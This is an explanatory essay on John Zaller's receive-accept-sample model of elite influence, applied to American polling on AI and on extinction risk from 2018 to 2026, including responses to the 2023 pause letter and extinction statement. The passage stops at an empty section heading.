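# Zaller's elite cue theory and public opinion on AI risk

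## How does Zaller think elites shape public opinion?

According to elite cue theory, most citizens form their opinions on public issues from messages that politicians, experts and other prominent people send through the media. They have no direct experience of subjects such as foreign wars or trade policy, and little time to study them. The American political scientist John Zaller developed the best-known version of the theory. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he proposed that people receive some messages, accept some of those, and answer pollsters from whatever accepted ideas come to mind. Political scientists call this the receive-accept-sample (RAS) model. Artificial intelligence is a useful case for the model because pollsters were asking Americans about the technology before the two main parties had taken clear sides.

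Zaller built the model largely from existing research. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), he described his 1992 book as a synthesis of findings on persuasion, memory and attitude change, most of which were already at least a decade old when he wrote it.

### Elites, considerations, awareness and predispositions

By elites, Zaller means the politicians, officials, journalists, experts and activists whose messages reach the public through the media, whether or not they are wealthy or wise. He starts from the journalist Walter Lippmann's observation that people hold opinions about far more of the world than they can see for themselves, and so depend on strangers to tell them about the rest.

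Zaller defines a consideration as any reason that might lead a person to decide an issue one way or the other. The definition is at the start of *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion*, the chapter of his 1992 book that introduces the model. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) give the example of someone who thinks of "Pentagon waste" while answering a question about defence spending, a thought that may settle the answer by itself.

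Political awareness is how closely a person follows politics and how well they understand what they come across. Researchers usually measure it with a short quiz on political facts. Predispositions are a person's stable values, interests and party attachments, which make some messages welcome and others unwelcome. "Every opinion is a marriage of information and predisposition," Zaller writes in *Information, predispositions, and opinion*, another chapter of the book. Elites supply most of the information.

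### The four axioms

Four axioms connect these terms. Magazinnik quotes Zaller's wording of them in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, lecture slides for an MIT course.

The reception axiom is that the more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it. A television playing in the next room exposes people to a speech, but they have not received it in Zaller's sense unless they understand its point.

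Zaller's resistance axiom holds that people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only to the extent that they have the background information to notice the conflict. He calls the messages that carry this information cueing messages. Suppose a committed conservative hears a technical argument for a new regulation. If she knows that liberal groups support the regulation and conservatives oppose it, she has grounds to discount the argument. If she knows neither fact, she may find the argument reasonable. As a result, the least informed people, though hard to reach, are the easiest to persuade once they receive a message.

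According to the accessibility axiom, the more recently a person has thought about a consideration, the faster it or a related idea comes to mind. The response axiom is that people answer a survey question by averaging across the considerations accessible to them at that moment.

These last two axioms contradict the usual assumption that people answering a poll report opinions they already have. Zaller and Feldman had good reason to doubt that assumption. When interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions twice in 1980, six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. In an older experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, but 73% were willing when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

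Zaller and Feldman examined what lay behind people's survey answers using a 1987 study that asked respondents to talk through their thoughts on government jobs, public services and aid to Black Americans. When interviewers made respondents stop and think before answering, about three-quarters showed some internal conflict on each issue. In May, one teacher emphatically favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Zaller and Feldman thought that a different part of the same mixed set of ideas had come to mind, and that the teacher had not changed sides.

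The survey-answer rule has a simple form, which Wikisum's *The nature and origins of mass opinion*, an archived set of student notes on the book, gives as:

Pr(liberal answer) = L / (L + C)

Here L and C are the numbers of liberal and conservative considerations available in the person's mind. Someone with six liberal considerations and two conservative ones gives the liberal answer three times in four. On this view, lasting opinion change is a gradual shift in the mix of considerations.

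### The core formula, with an example

For the effect of a single message, the model reduces to a product. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, reproduces it from Zaller's book:

Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance | reception)

The last term is the probability that a person accepts the message after receiving it. Awareness makes people more likely to receive a message. If the message is uncongenial, awareness also makes them less likely to accept it once received, because aware people are better at recognizing what to resist.

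This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the theory's implications. A politician from one party sends out a message arguing for a position that nobody held beforehand. "Supporters" are people predisposed towards that party, and "opponents" are people predisposed against it.

| Awareness | Reception | Opponents who accept, if they receive it | Opponents who change | Supporters who accept, if they receive it | Supporters who change | Gap |
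|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

There is no party gap among the least aware, because few of them hear the message and those who do cannot tell whose side it serves. The gap is widest among the most aware. Nearly all of them hear the message, so their predispositions decide whether they change their minds, and 72% of supporters do, compared with only 18% of opponents.

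The opponents' column also peaks in the middle. Moderately aware people are the most open to persuasion by the other side because they pay enough attention to hear its message but too little to resist it reliably. Researchers who compared only the most and least aware opponents would find 18% and 16% and might conclude that awareness made no difference.

### When elites agree and when they divide

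If leaders of both parties endorse the message, aware opponents no longer have a partisan reason to reject it, so their acceptance stays at 0.8 like everyone else's. The share of people who change their minds then rises with awareness in both parties, from 16% to 40% to 72%. Zaller calls this pattern of rising support the mainstream effect.

Zaller opens *The mainstream and polarization effects* with a case from the summer of 1971. With inflation approaching 7%, President Nixon announced wage and price controls on television, a major departure from his administration's policy. Commentators across the political spectrum praised the decision. Columbia University researchers happened to be surveying political activists at the time, and found that support rose from 37% to 82% among Republicans but barely changed among Democrats, who already tended to favour controls. In Gallup polls taken before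 and after the speech, public support rose by about 10 percentage points. The most attentive people changed their views the most, as the reception axiom implies. But Republicans simply following a Republican president would have produced much the same jump, so the case is better evidence for the role of attention than for the role of agreement between the parties.

The polarization effect appears when each party sends its own message. Suppose the two messages are equally strong and the same invented numbers represent the chance that a person stores a consideration from each. A highly aware supporter of one party has a 0.72 chance of storing a consideration from her own side's message and a 0.18 chance of storing one from the other side's. Over many messages, 80% of the considerations she has in mind favour her party, compared with 20% for a highly aware supporter of the other party. For moderately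 aware partisans, the shares favouring that same party are 57% and 43%. The least aware have an even mix of considerations whichever party they support. By the survey-answer rule, each group's poll answers divide in the same proportions.

Zaller's main case is the Vietnam War. In 1964 Congress backed President Johnson's request for authority to use force, with only two senators voting against, and a pro-war mainstream formed. An antiwar message then developed, though the official message was louder. Zaller needed a version of his model with two opposing flows of communication to analyse this, and he had proposed one in *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991).

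Between 1964 and 1966, highly informed liberals turned against the Vietnam War while moderately informed liberals became more supportive of it. Zaller's model explains that the loud pro-war message reached both groups, while the quieter antiwar message reached mainly the well informed. If liberals had merely been reasoning from their values to an antiwar position, it is hard to see why the moderately informed would have first become more supportive of the war. Zaller considers this divergence the clearest evidence that opinion depends on the flow of messages. He acknowledges that Vietnam was the only case in the book to which he applied the two-message model in full.

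A later example also distinguishes the effect of partisanship from that of settled values. In December 2007, when George W. Bush was running a budget deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. Four years later, when Barack Obama was running one, Republicans were more likely to say so. In both years the gap was largest among the best informed. The political scientist Michael Tesler supplied these data for Zaller's 2012 essay. Zaller concedes that even these surveys contain no direct evidence of what messages anyone heard.

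### More than copying the party line

In Zaller's model, a party label only helps an aware listener decide whether to resist an argument. The argument itself supplies the consideration. It may come from a scientist or a general with no party role, and the trusted figure may be a recognised voice of the left or right who holds no office. Zaller mentions the singer Bono and the radio host Rush Limbaugh. People often reduce the theory to the claim that citizens find out where their party stands and adopt its position. Experiments on party cues, meaning information about which party or leader supports or opposes something, usually test that narrower claim.

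The two claims also lead to different predictions about the least aware people. If people copied their party, opponents should reject the other side's message whenever they encountered it, but in the invented example the least aware opponents accept it as readily as supporters do. When the parties agree, Zaller expects attentive people to move most, while the copying claim implies nothing about who will. A poll in which Republicans agree with Republican leaders and Democrats with Democratic ones fits both accounts. To distinguish them, researchers need a measure of awareness and some record of what elites were saying, preferably at more than one date.

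### Tests that went against the model

Where researchers have had such measures, the results have not always supported Zaller. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, studied the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. The Conservatives backed the agreement, and the Liberals and New Democrats opposed it. Interviewers spoke to about 80 voters on each of the campaign's 47 days. Reception worked much as Zaller expected. In the top third of awareness, 65% of voters knew where the parties stood on closer ties with the United States, compared with 30% in the bottom third. But acceptance did not work as he expected, because among voters who had received the parties' messages, predispositions shaped opinion strongly but no more strongly for the aware than for the unaware.

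This is weaker evidence against Zaller than it looks. Dobrzynska and Blais counted voters as having received the messages if they could correctly name the parties' positions, which is the cueing information that Zaller thinks makes resistance possible. Everyone in the acceptance test already had this information, so greater awareness could add less. Their other objection is harder to answer. Zaller expects awareness to matter less when messages are intense and familiar, but he gives no firm rule for judging intensity or familiarity, so a defender can always decide afterwards that awareness should not have mattered in a given campaign.

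Enns disputes the reception half of Zaller's model. If 20 liberal messages and 10 conservative ones are circulating, a person who receives nine-tenths of them hears far more than a person who receives one-tenth, but the expected mix for both is two-thirds liberal. If opinion depends on the mix, both people's opinions should change together, and Enns found that the most and least informed Americans did shift in the same direction at the same time on Vietnam and on defence spending. The objection has some force because Zaller's own rule for how people answer survey questions is also a ratio. But it does little to undermine the acceptance half, since people who hear the same mix can still accept different parts of it.

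### Zaller's second thoughts

In 2012, Zaller criticized his book severely but still thought its core, the RAS model, was sound. He said the model explains only one kind of opinion, the positions people state in surveys after elites have led them there, and that he had written as if this were nearly the whole subject. He suggested that *Nature and Origins of Ideological Opinion* would have been a more apt title.

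Zaller had left out opinions that elites cannot easily shape, such as some people's views on abortion. Some people who cared a great deal about the issue kept their view and changed their party. This can look like cue-taking because it also strengthens the correlation between party and abortion attitudes, which rose from .04 in 1982 to .36 in 1997 among the best-informed respondents in one long-running study.

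Zaller also came to see Vietnam differently. He believes that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson both expected the war to fail but continued it because they thought voters would punish a president who let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no public commitment to preventing that. Zaller calls the opinion the presidents feared "latent opinion," a term he borrows from the political scientist V. O. Key. It is the opinion people will hold later, often at the next election, once the other party has attacked the decision and its results are known.

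Politicians avoid giving cues that they expect to fail, so nearly all evidence from real events is skewed toward cues that had a good chance of working. Anyone who measures elite influence from that evidence alone will overestimate it. Zaller also took seriously a finding by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz that people who adopt their leaders' positions give those positions little weight when they vote. He wondered whether some elite-led opinion is lip service.

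Zaller also revised his account of where messages begin. The book had included a parable about Purple Land, an imaginary country where science-minded experts work out good policies and the parties pass them down. He now thought that interest groups, activists and political intellectuals start most new partisan conflicts.

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman separately objects to how Zaller treats journalists. Zaller begins the book by counting them among the elites who shape opinion, but Friedman argues that by the end he has reduced them to messengers who carry politicians' cues to the public. Yet reporters choose which facts to report and how to interpret them, and a story's content may persuade people regardless of who benefits. Friedman points again to Vietnam, where reporters had to choose between optimistic senior officials and pessimistic young field officers. He finds only one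 antiwar cue from a political leader in Zaller's account, a set of Senate hearings in 1966, which came after critical television reports and hundreds of campus teach-ins. If informed liberals turned against the war because of what they saw on the news, the reception axiom still holds, but party leaders were responsible for much less of the shift. In his 2012 essay, Zaller grants that news may influence opinion independently and that he should have given the possibility more attention.

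### What experiments on party cues have found

Politicians choose when to give cues, but in an experiment the researcher decides who sees them. *Partisan Elites as Culprits?* (Bisgaard and Slothuus, 2018) combined two such experiments with a real event in Denmark, and found that party cues can narrow partisan gaps as well as widen them. Denmark's centre-right government had suddenly begun to describe the public budget deficit as much more serious, and a panel survey interviewed the same people in five closely spaced waves around the change. Supporters of the governing party came to see the deficit as more serious, while supporters of other parties rejected the message. Because government supporters usually have a more positive view of the economy, the new cue narrowed the gap between the two groups and could even close it.

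Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, tested whether such influence holds in ordinary news coverage. Earlier experiments had often used short artificial texts with an obvious party label. Skytte sampled 70 real articles about political proposals and prepared each with and without its party cues. Across survey experiments with 12,177 Americans, the cues had "mostly modest effects on policy opinions".

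The results are compatible. Bisgaard and Slothuus studied how people perceived a fact about the economy after a governing party had conspicuously changed its message. Skytte studied policy opinions, using cues that were often subtle and surrounded by other information. Also, a reader who can guess which party wants a tax cut has the cue even when the article doesn't name the party. Skytte's experiments therefore measure the effect of one more mention, which may be very small for an aware reader of a familiar dispute. They are evidence against the claim that a party label in a news story will, by itself, swing large numbers of people. Zaller's model doesn't depend on that claim, because in it opinion shifts as considerations slowly build up, but a single-article experiment cannot show whether that build-up happens.

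## What did Americans think about AI before the parties took sides?

In 2018 most Americans would have had trouble guessing which party wanted tighter control of AI, because neither had made it a signature issue. That June, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI. Their employer, the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of the University of Oxford, published the full results. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) analysed some of them further.

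The two researchers did not set out to test Zaller's theory, and neither publication cites him, so applying his model to their results is a later inference. The survey is still a useful baseline because people answered it when there were few party cues about AI.

### Hopes, fears and priorities in 2018

The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people from its online panel, then selected 2,000 who matched the adult population on gender, age, race and education. It weighted their answers, partly by how they had voted in 2016. After reading a short definition of AI and five examples of its use, such as translation or spam filtering, 41% of respondents supported developing AI and 22% opposed it.

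Opinion was more evenly divided on high-level machine intelligence, which the researchers defined as machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than today's median human. About 31% supported developing it, 27% opposed it, 29% took neither side and 12% did not know. The researchers also asked how it would affect humanity in the long run.

| Expected effect | Share of respondents |
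|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Don't know | 18% |

More people expected harm than benefit. The 12% may include some who feared a disaster short of extinction, since the answer covered both.

These fears did not make AI a high priority. When respondents judged 15 global risks, they gave harmful consequences of AI an average 45% chance of happening within ten years, compared with 69% for natural disasters. Only synthetic biology scored as low. Yet the median respondent saw a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. To explain this, the Center for the Governance of AI suggests that the average American may not have thought of AI as a serious global risk, or may have expected the damage to come later.

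About 82% of respondents agreed that AI, robots or both need careful management, and only 6% disagreed. Zhang and Dafoe also described 13 "governance challenges", problems that companies and governments might need to manage, and had each respondent rate the importance of a random five from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The averages ranged only from 2.47 to 2.62. Data privacy scored highest, and keeping AI systems safe and aligned with human values scored 2.55. Failures of critical AI systems scored lowest, even though the description mentioned the possible death of at least 10% of all humans. The researchers think respondents rated this challenge lower because it seemed unlikely.

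Privacy, surveillance, online manipulation and cyber attacks ranked highest when Zhang and Dafoe combined importance with likelihood. They note that the media were covering these issues widely at the time. Zaller's accessibility axiom would predict this result, but news coverage is probably not the whole explanation. For example, Facebook was the least trusted company in the survey, which took place soon after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. But respondents to a pilot survey in July 2017, before the scandal broke, already trusted it much less than other companies.

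### Small differences between the parties

Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans, by a statistically significant 0.20 standard deviations after the researchers accounted for age, education, income and other characteristics. For high-level machine intelligence, the gap between the parties was 0.11 standard deviations and not significant, although Republicans were slightly more supportive than independents. The researchers caution against giving these last results much weight, because the differences were small and the estimates imprecise.

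Party did not significantly predict how important people thought the governance challenges were. Democrats rated them 0.13 points higher than Republicans did on the four-point scale, with a standard error of 0.07. This difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, so a small party gap may have existed. The figure also seems to describe only one challenge, bias in hiring, because the researchers let party differences vary across all 13. The age gap was much larger, with people aged 73 and over giving ratings 0.44 points higher than those under 38.

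If elites had been sending a shared message about AI, Zaller's mainstream effect would mean that support rose with political awareness. The researchers' analysis didn't include a measure of awareness, but education is a rough substitute. Among college graduates, 57% supported developing AI, compared with 29% of people with a high school education or less. Graduates may have heard more optimistic messages about technology, but the researchers suggest that less educated workers also have more to fear from automation. For high-level machine intelligence, the education gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for other characteristics.

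Zhang and Dafoe also found that trust in companies, governments and international bodies did not predict support for developing AI, although such trust is associated with support for genetically modified food and nanotechnology. Perhaps Americans did not yet connect AI with particular institutions, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

### Messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether short messages could change people's policy views. Every respondent read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The other groups each read one of three messages, none of which named a party.

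The nationalist message reported calls from military and technology leaders for more investment to stay ahead of China, and quoted a National Security Council official. The war-risk message warned that a race could lead to catastrophic accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons, and quoted Elon Musk on a third world war. The threat-to-humanity message repeated that warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization or, if managed well, could benefit the world.

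| Message | Agree that the US should invest more in military AI | Agree that the US should work hard to cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 50% |
| Threat to humanity | 50% | 51% |

The only significant effect came from the war-risk message, which reduced support for military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI puts the reduction at 27%, which matches the relative drop in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. Agreement fell by three percentage points, and disagreement rose from 14% to 20%.

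Even this effect may be a fluke. The threat-to-humanity message contained an identical paragraph about war but did not reduce support for military investment. Three messages and two questions make six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

Zaller's model would predict that Democrats and Republicans accept a message about equally often when it has no party source, because readers have little way to tell which side it serves. A new consideration should also count for more when people have few others. Under his survey-answer rule, someone with one consideration on each side has a 50% chance of giving a favourable answer, and one more opposing consideration cuts that to 33%. For someone with ten on each side, it cuts the chance only to 48%. If most Americans had thought little about an AI arms race in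 2018, the messages should have changed their answers.

The design of the 2018 experiment makes its null results hard to interpret, however. The control group had also just read about a race with China, and the statement on military investment mentioned both the danger of falling behind and the danger of making the race worse. Everyone had therefore seen a reason for and a reason against investment before answering. Mentioning a rival can affect answers, as a later Gallup poll shows. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53% did if another country was building them.

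The groups were also small, at about 500 people each. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly six percentage points, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect of three or four points. They report average effects for the whole sample, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. An attentive Democrat, for instance, might have associated a National Security Council official with the Trump administration and resisted the nationalist message. Some respondents may also have skimmed the text and so never received the message in Zaller's sense.

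### Were people making up their answers?

"Don't know" rates give some idea of how familiar the questions were. They were 10% for questions about developing AI and 12% for developing high-level machine intelligence, but about 25% for whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. When people were asked to rate a country's AI research, the rates were 23% for the United States and 27% for China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), many adults were still unsure which of the two countries was ahead.

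People with no opinion before the interview can still pick an answer, so a low "don't know" rate does not show that they had one. More than a quarter of respondents chose "neither support nor oppose" on both questions about development. The researchers had also just told respondents what AI was, which probably helped them answer, because many people had only a vague idea of it. Most respondents who saw a list of products thought that Google Search and Google Translate did not use AI.

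Unstable opinions often change with the wording of a question, and Zhang and Dafoe tested two changes in wording. People were about equally likely to want careful management whether the statement referred to AI, robots or both. They also gave similar answers about jobs whether the question specified 10, 20 or 50 years. These results are only weak evidence of stable opinions, because neither change gave people a new reason to answer differently, unlike the extra question in the experiment on communist reporters. Zhang and Dafoe interviewed each person only once, so they could not check whether people would give the same answers six months later.

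People who expected good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence tended to support developing it (a correlation of 0.69), so the answers were not random. These people may have had a settled attitude towards technology. Zaller's model would also produce this pattern, because the same few considerations could stay in mind throughout one interview. The 82% who wanted careful management probably held that view in some general form, although agreeing committed them to very little. The answers about high-level machine intelligence were more likely improvised, because many respondents had only just read what it was.

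Some of the ideas people drew on may not have come from political elites. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, cites a survey in eight countries in which people's main sources of information about AI were social media, television news and commentary, and films or TV shows. She also criticizes survey questions about AI that don't specify who is using it or for what, and argues that when people consider a specific use, they often rely on attitudes they already have. Views on some of those uses already differed by party. In 2019, 59% of American adults found it acceptable for police to use facial recognition to look for threats in public places, but support was much lower among Democrats and Black Americans.

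### What state politicians were doing

If party cues were weak, politicians may have agreed about AI or said little about it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined early AI policymaking in the states. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators. By early 2022, 129 legislative offices in 44 states had responded, a rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

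Of those who responded, 96% supported careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But the sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the survey could have missed a real gap of 15 percentage points. Larger gaps still appeared on some questions. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans, and 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

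Jacobson and colleagues also studied four legislative debates in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. They identify four triggers that can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the issue is attached to.

The Idaho debate shows that it matters how a problem is defined. In 2019, legislators considered a bill on algorithms that assess defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased, and met resistance. The Republican sponsor then emphasized transparency and agreed to drop a requirement that the algorithms be free of bias. The amended bill passed unanimously.

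In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against requiring certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that early agreement on light rules may hide disagreement about stronger ones.

Colorado's two debates involved different participants. In 2021, insurance associations opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes. But industry does not always push Republicans against regulation. In Idaho, a trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill because the algorithms threatened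 its members' business.

The facial recognition bill applied to schools as well as the police, which helped separate it from the usual partisan arguments about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping," in which advocates attach a new issue to whichever policy area gives them the best chance of success.

The two Colorado bills differed in several of these respects at once, so comparing them cannot show which mattered most. All four debates ended in new laws, so the study leaves out any bills that party conflict blocked. The four triggers explain how politicians come to disagree, but Zaller's model starts after that point. Public opinion would follow only if people heard about the disagreement. The Colorado insurance vote offered a clear party cue, but probably only to the few people following it.

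## Did the 2023 extinction statements change public opinion?

In the spring of 2023, AI scientists and company executives warned the public that AI could threaten human survival. Polls offer little evidence that these warnings changed many people's opinions. Much of the worry existed before the warnings, and the largest recorded rise in concern about AI came while Americans were also becoming familiar with ChatGPT.

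### Expert warnings without a party label

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it by early April. The Sentience Institute, a research group that surveys attitudes to AI, puts the eventual total at over 33,700 signatures.

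On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organizers hoped to make severe AI risks a more acceptable subject of debate, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong.

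The signatories were elites in Zaller's sense, but few had any obvious connection to an American party. The only former head of state named in the press release had led Estonia. Attentive Democrats and Republicans therefore had little partisan reason to resist the message. Experts did not all agree, however, and critics of the pause letter argued that it exaggerated the risks and threatened useful research.

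Zaller did not write about this case, but his model implies that concern about extinction should have risen among supporters of both parties after the warnings, especially among politically aware people, who were the most likely to hear them. Once coverage stopped, the idea should have come to mind less easily. Poll questions about extinction remind people of it, so any fading should be clearest when people are asked to name their own concerns.

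### Concern before and after the statements

Fear of extinction from AI was growing before either warning. Monmouth University asked Americans in April 2015 and late January 2023 how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% to 55%. The second poll had only 805 respondents and a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points, but the 11-point increase is probably real.

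In both years, just over 40% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good, so a general rise in pessimism about AI does not explain the greater fear of extinction. Something other than the 2023 statements must have raised that fear. The eight-year gap leaves many possible causes, including earlier warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, films, and ChatGPT, which 60% of respondents had heard of.

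In mid-May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety's statement, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought uncontrollable effects of AI could put humankind's future at risk. The Center, which thought that much of the public already agreed with it, cited the figure in its press release as evidence of "growing public sentiment".

YouGov has the best polling series on extinction itself. On 3 April 2023, it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race (YouGov 2023), and it has repeated the question several times since.

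| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov found slightly less concern in November than in April, and the share who were not concerned grew from 40% to 47%, so the May statement does not appear to have produced a lasting rise in concern. These figures would not show a brief rise in June that had disappeared by November. They also cannot rule out an effect of the pause letter, because YouGov first asked the question a few days after the letter came out.

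Rethink Priorities, a research group, came closer to measuring an immediate reaction. It surveyed about 2,400 people in mid-April and a similar number in early June, days after the May statement. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) lists both sets of results. The share of people who worried at least "a fair amount" in daily life about AI's negative effects rose from 29% to 32%, a change barely larger than the margin of error.

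In the June survey, 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence and 26% disagreed. This measures the sentence's appeal, but there is no earlier result to compare it with. YouGov also polled the public on the sentence in June and found 55% agreement. In July, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, found 70% agreement among voters. The difference between pollsters using the same words was larger than any change over time that YouGov or Rethink Priorities detected.

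Support for action did not move much either. YouGov found 58% in favour of a six-month pause in April, 56% in June and 58% in August. The progressive polling group Data for Progress found 62% support for a federal AI agency in both March and September.

YouGov found that concern about extinction had fallen to 36% by late 2024, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs. This fits the prediction that the idea would come to mind less easily as news coverage faded. But YouGov found that concern rose again by six points between March and June 2025, and nobody compared these polls with a measure of news coverage. Bentley University and Gallup found a similar pattern on a broader question. Semafor reports that after two years of improving attitudes, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026.

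### Did attentive people change most?

The largest jump appears in Pew Research Center's surveys on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. The figure was 52% by early August 2023 and stayed between 50% and 52% over the next three years.

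Both warnings came out during those eight months, but the question was about AI in daily life, so someone could have become more concerned without thinking about extinction. The rise also lasted, whereas concern in YouGov's series fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024.

Pew Research Center's polls allow a rough check on whether attentive people changed most. According to *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 16 points (from 31% to 47%) among those who had heard a lot about it, and by 19 points (from 39% to 58%) among those who had heard a little.

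Pew doesn't give figures for people who had heard nothing about AI, but its totals imply that the share of them who were more concerned than excited fell from about 46% in December to about 40% in August. Rounding makes these estimates imprecise. Still, concern seems to have risen only among people who had heard something about AI, as the reception axiom would predict, although the increase was not largest among those who had heard the most.

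This is a weak test of Zaller's prediction. Pew asked people how much they had heard about AI, which is only a rough substitute for political awareness. The share who had heard a lot also grew from 26% to 33% between the polls, according to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), so some people who had heard only a little in December had joined that group by August. If these newcomers were more worried than the group they joined, they would have raised its average level of worry even if nobody else changed their mind.

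A difference by awareness may have emerged later. In January 2023, Monmouth found similar levels of worry about extinction however much people had heard about AI. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all adults. But that group was probably small. If it made up 12% of the sample, as a similar group did in a Quinnipiac University poll a few months later, it contained about 130 people, and its result had a margin of error of eight or nine points.

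In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the shares at 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives. One would expect similar levels without party cues, but they do not show that the warnings affected both groups' views equally.

### ChatGPT, news, personal use and question wording

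OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks before Pew's December 2022 poll. By February 2023, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, and GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard came out in March. People who had never thought much about AI could now judge it from their own experience or a friend's. Zaller's model covers only the effect of messages from elites, so it can't explain any part of the rise in concern that came from using chatbots.

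News coverage is harder to treat as a separate explanation, because the warnings were part of the news. More people were hearing about AI, but the coverage also dealt with jobs, fake videos and students cheating. To separate the effect of the extinction warnings from that of other AI stories, a researcher would need to know who saw which stories, and none of these polls recorded that.

In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Age could explain some of this difference, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Monmouth had found the opposite age pattern three months earlier, with more worry among people aged 55 and over than among those under 35. Monmouth telephoned its respondents, while YouGov used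 volunteers from an online panel, so differences in who took part may affect each poll's apparent findings about users.

Later polls do not settle how personal use affects opinion. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. But in YouGov's June 2025 poll, weekly users were more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on society (51%) than a negative one (27%). Perhaps the people who gained experience with AI were not the ones who became more pessimistic.

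YouGov's first April poll mentioned the pause letter's "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction, which could have affected the answers. In the second poll, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, and 46% were still concerned, so the earlier mention probably made little difference.

Early in the second poll, 43% of respondents said they were concerned about the human race ending for any reason. Later, 46% said they were concerned about AI ending it, and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about extinction by nuclear weapons should also be worried about extinction in general. YouGov attributes the result to a known reasoning error, in which people judge a specific case to be more likely than the general case that includes it. Zaller's accessibility axiom suggests a similar explanation, since naming a cause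 brings reasons for worry to mind. Some of the concern recorded in any poll on AI and extinction may therefore not exist until respondents are asked about it.

### Experiments on warnings

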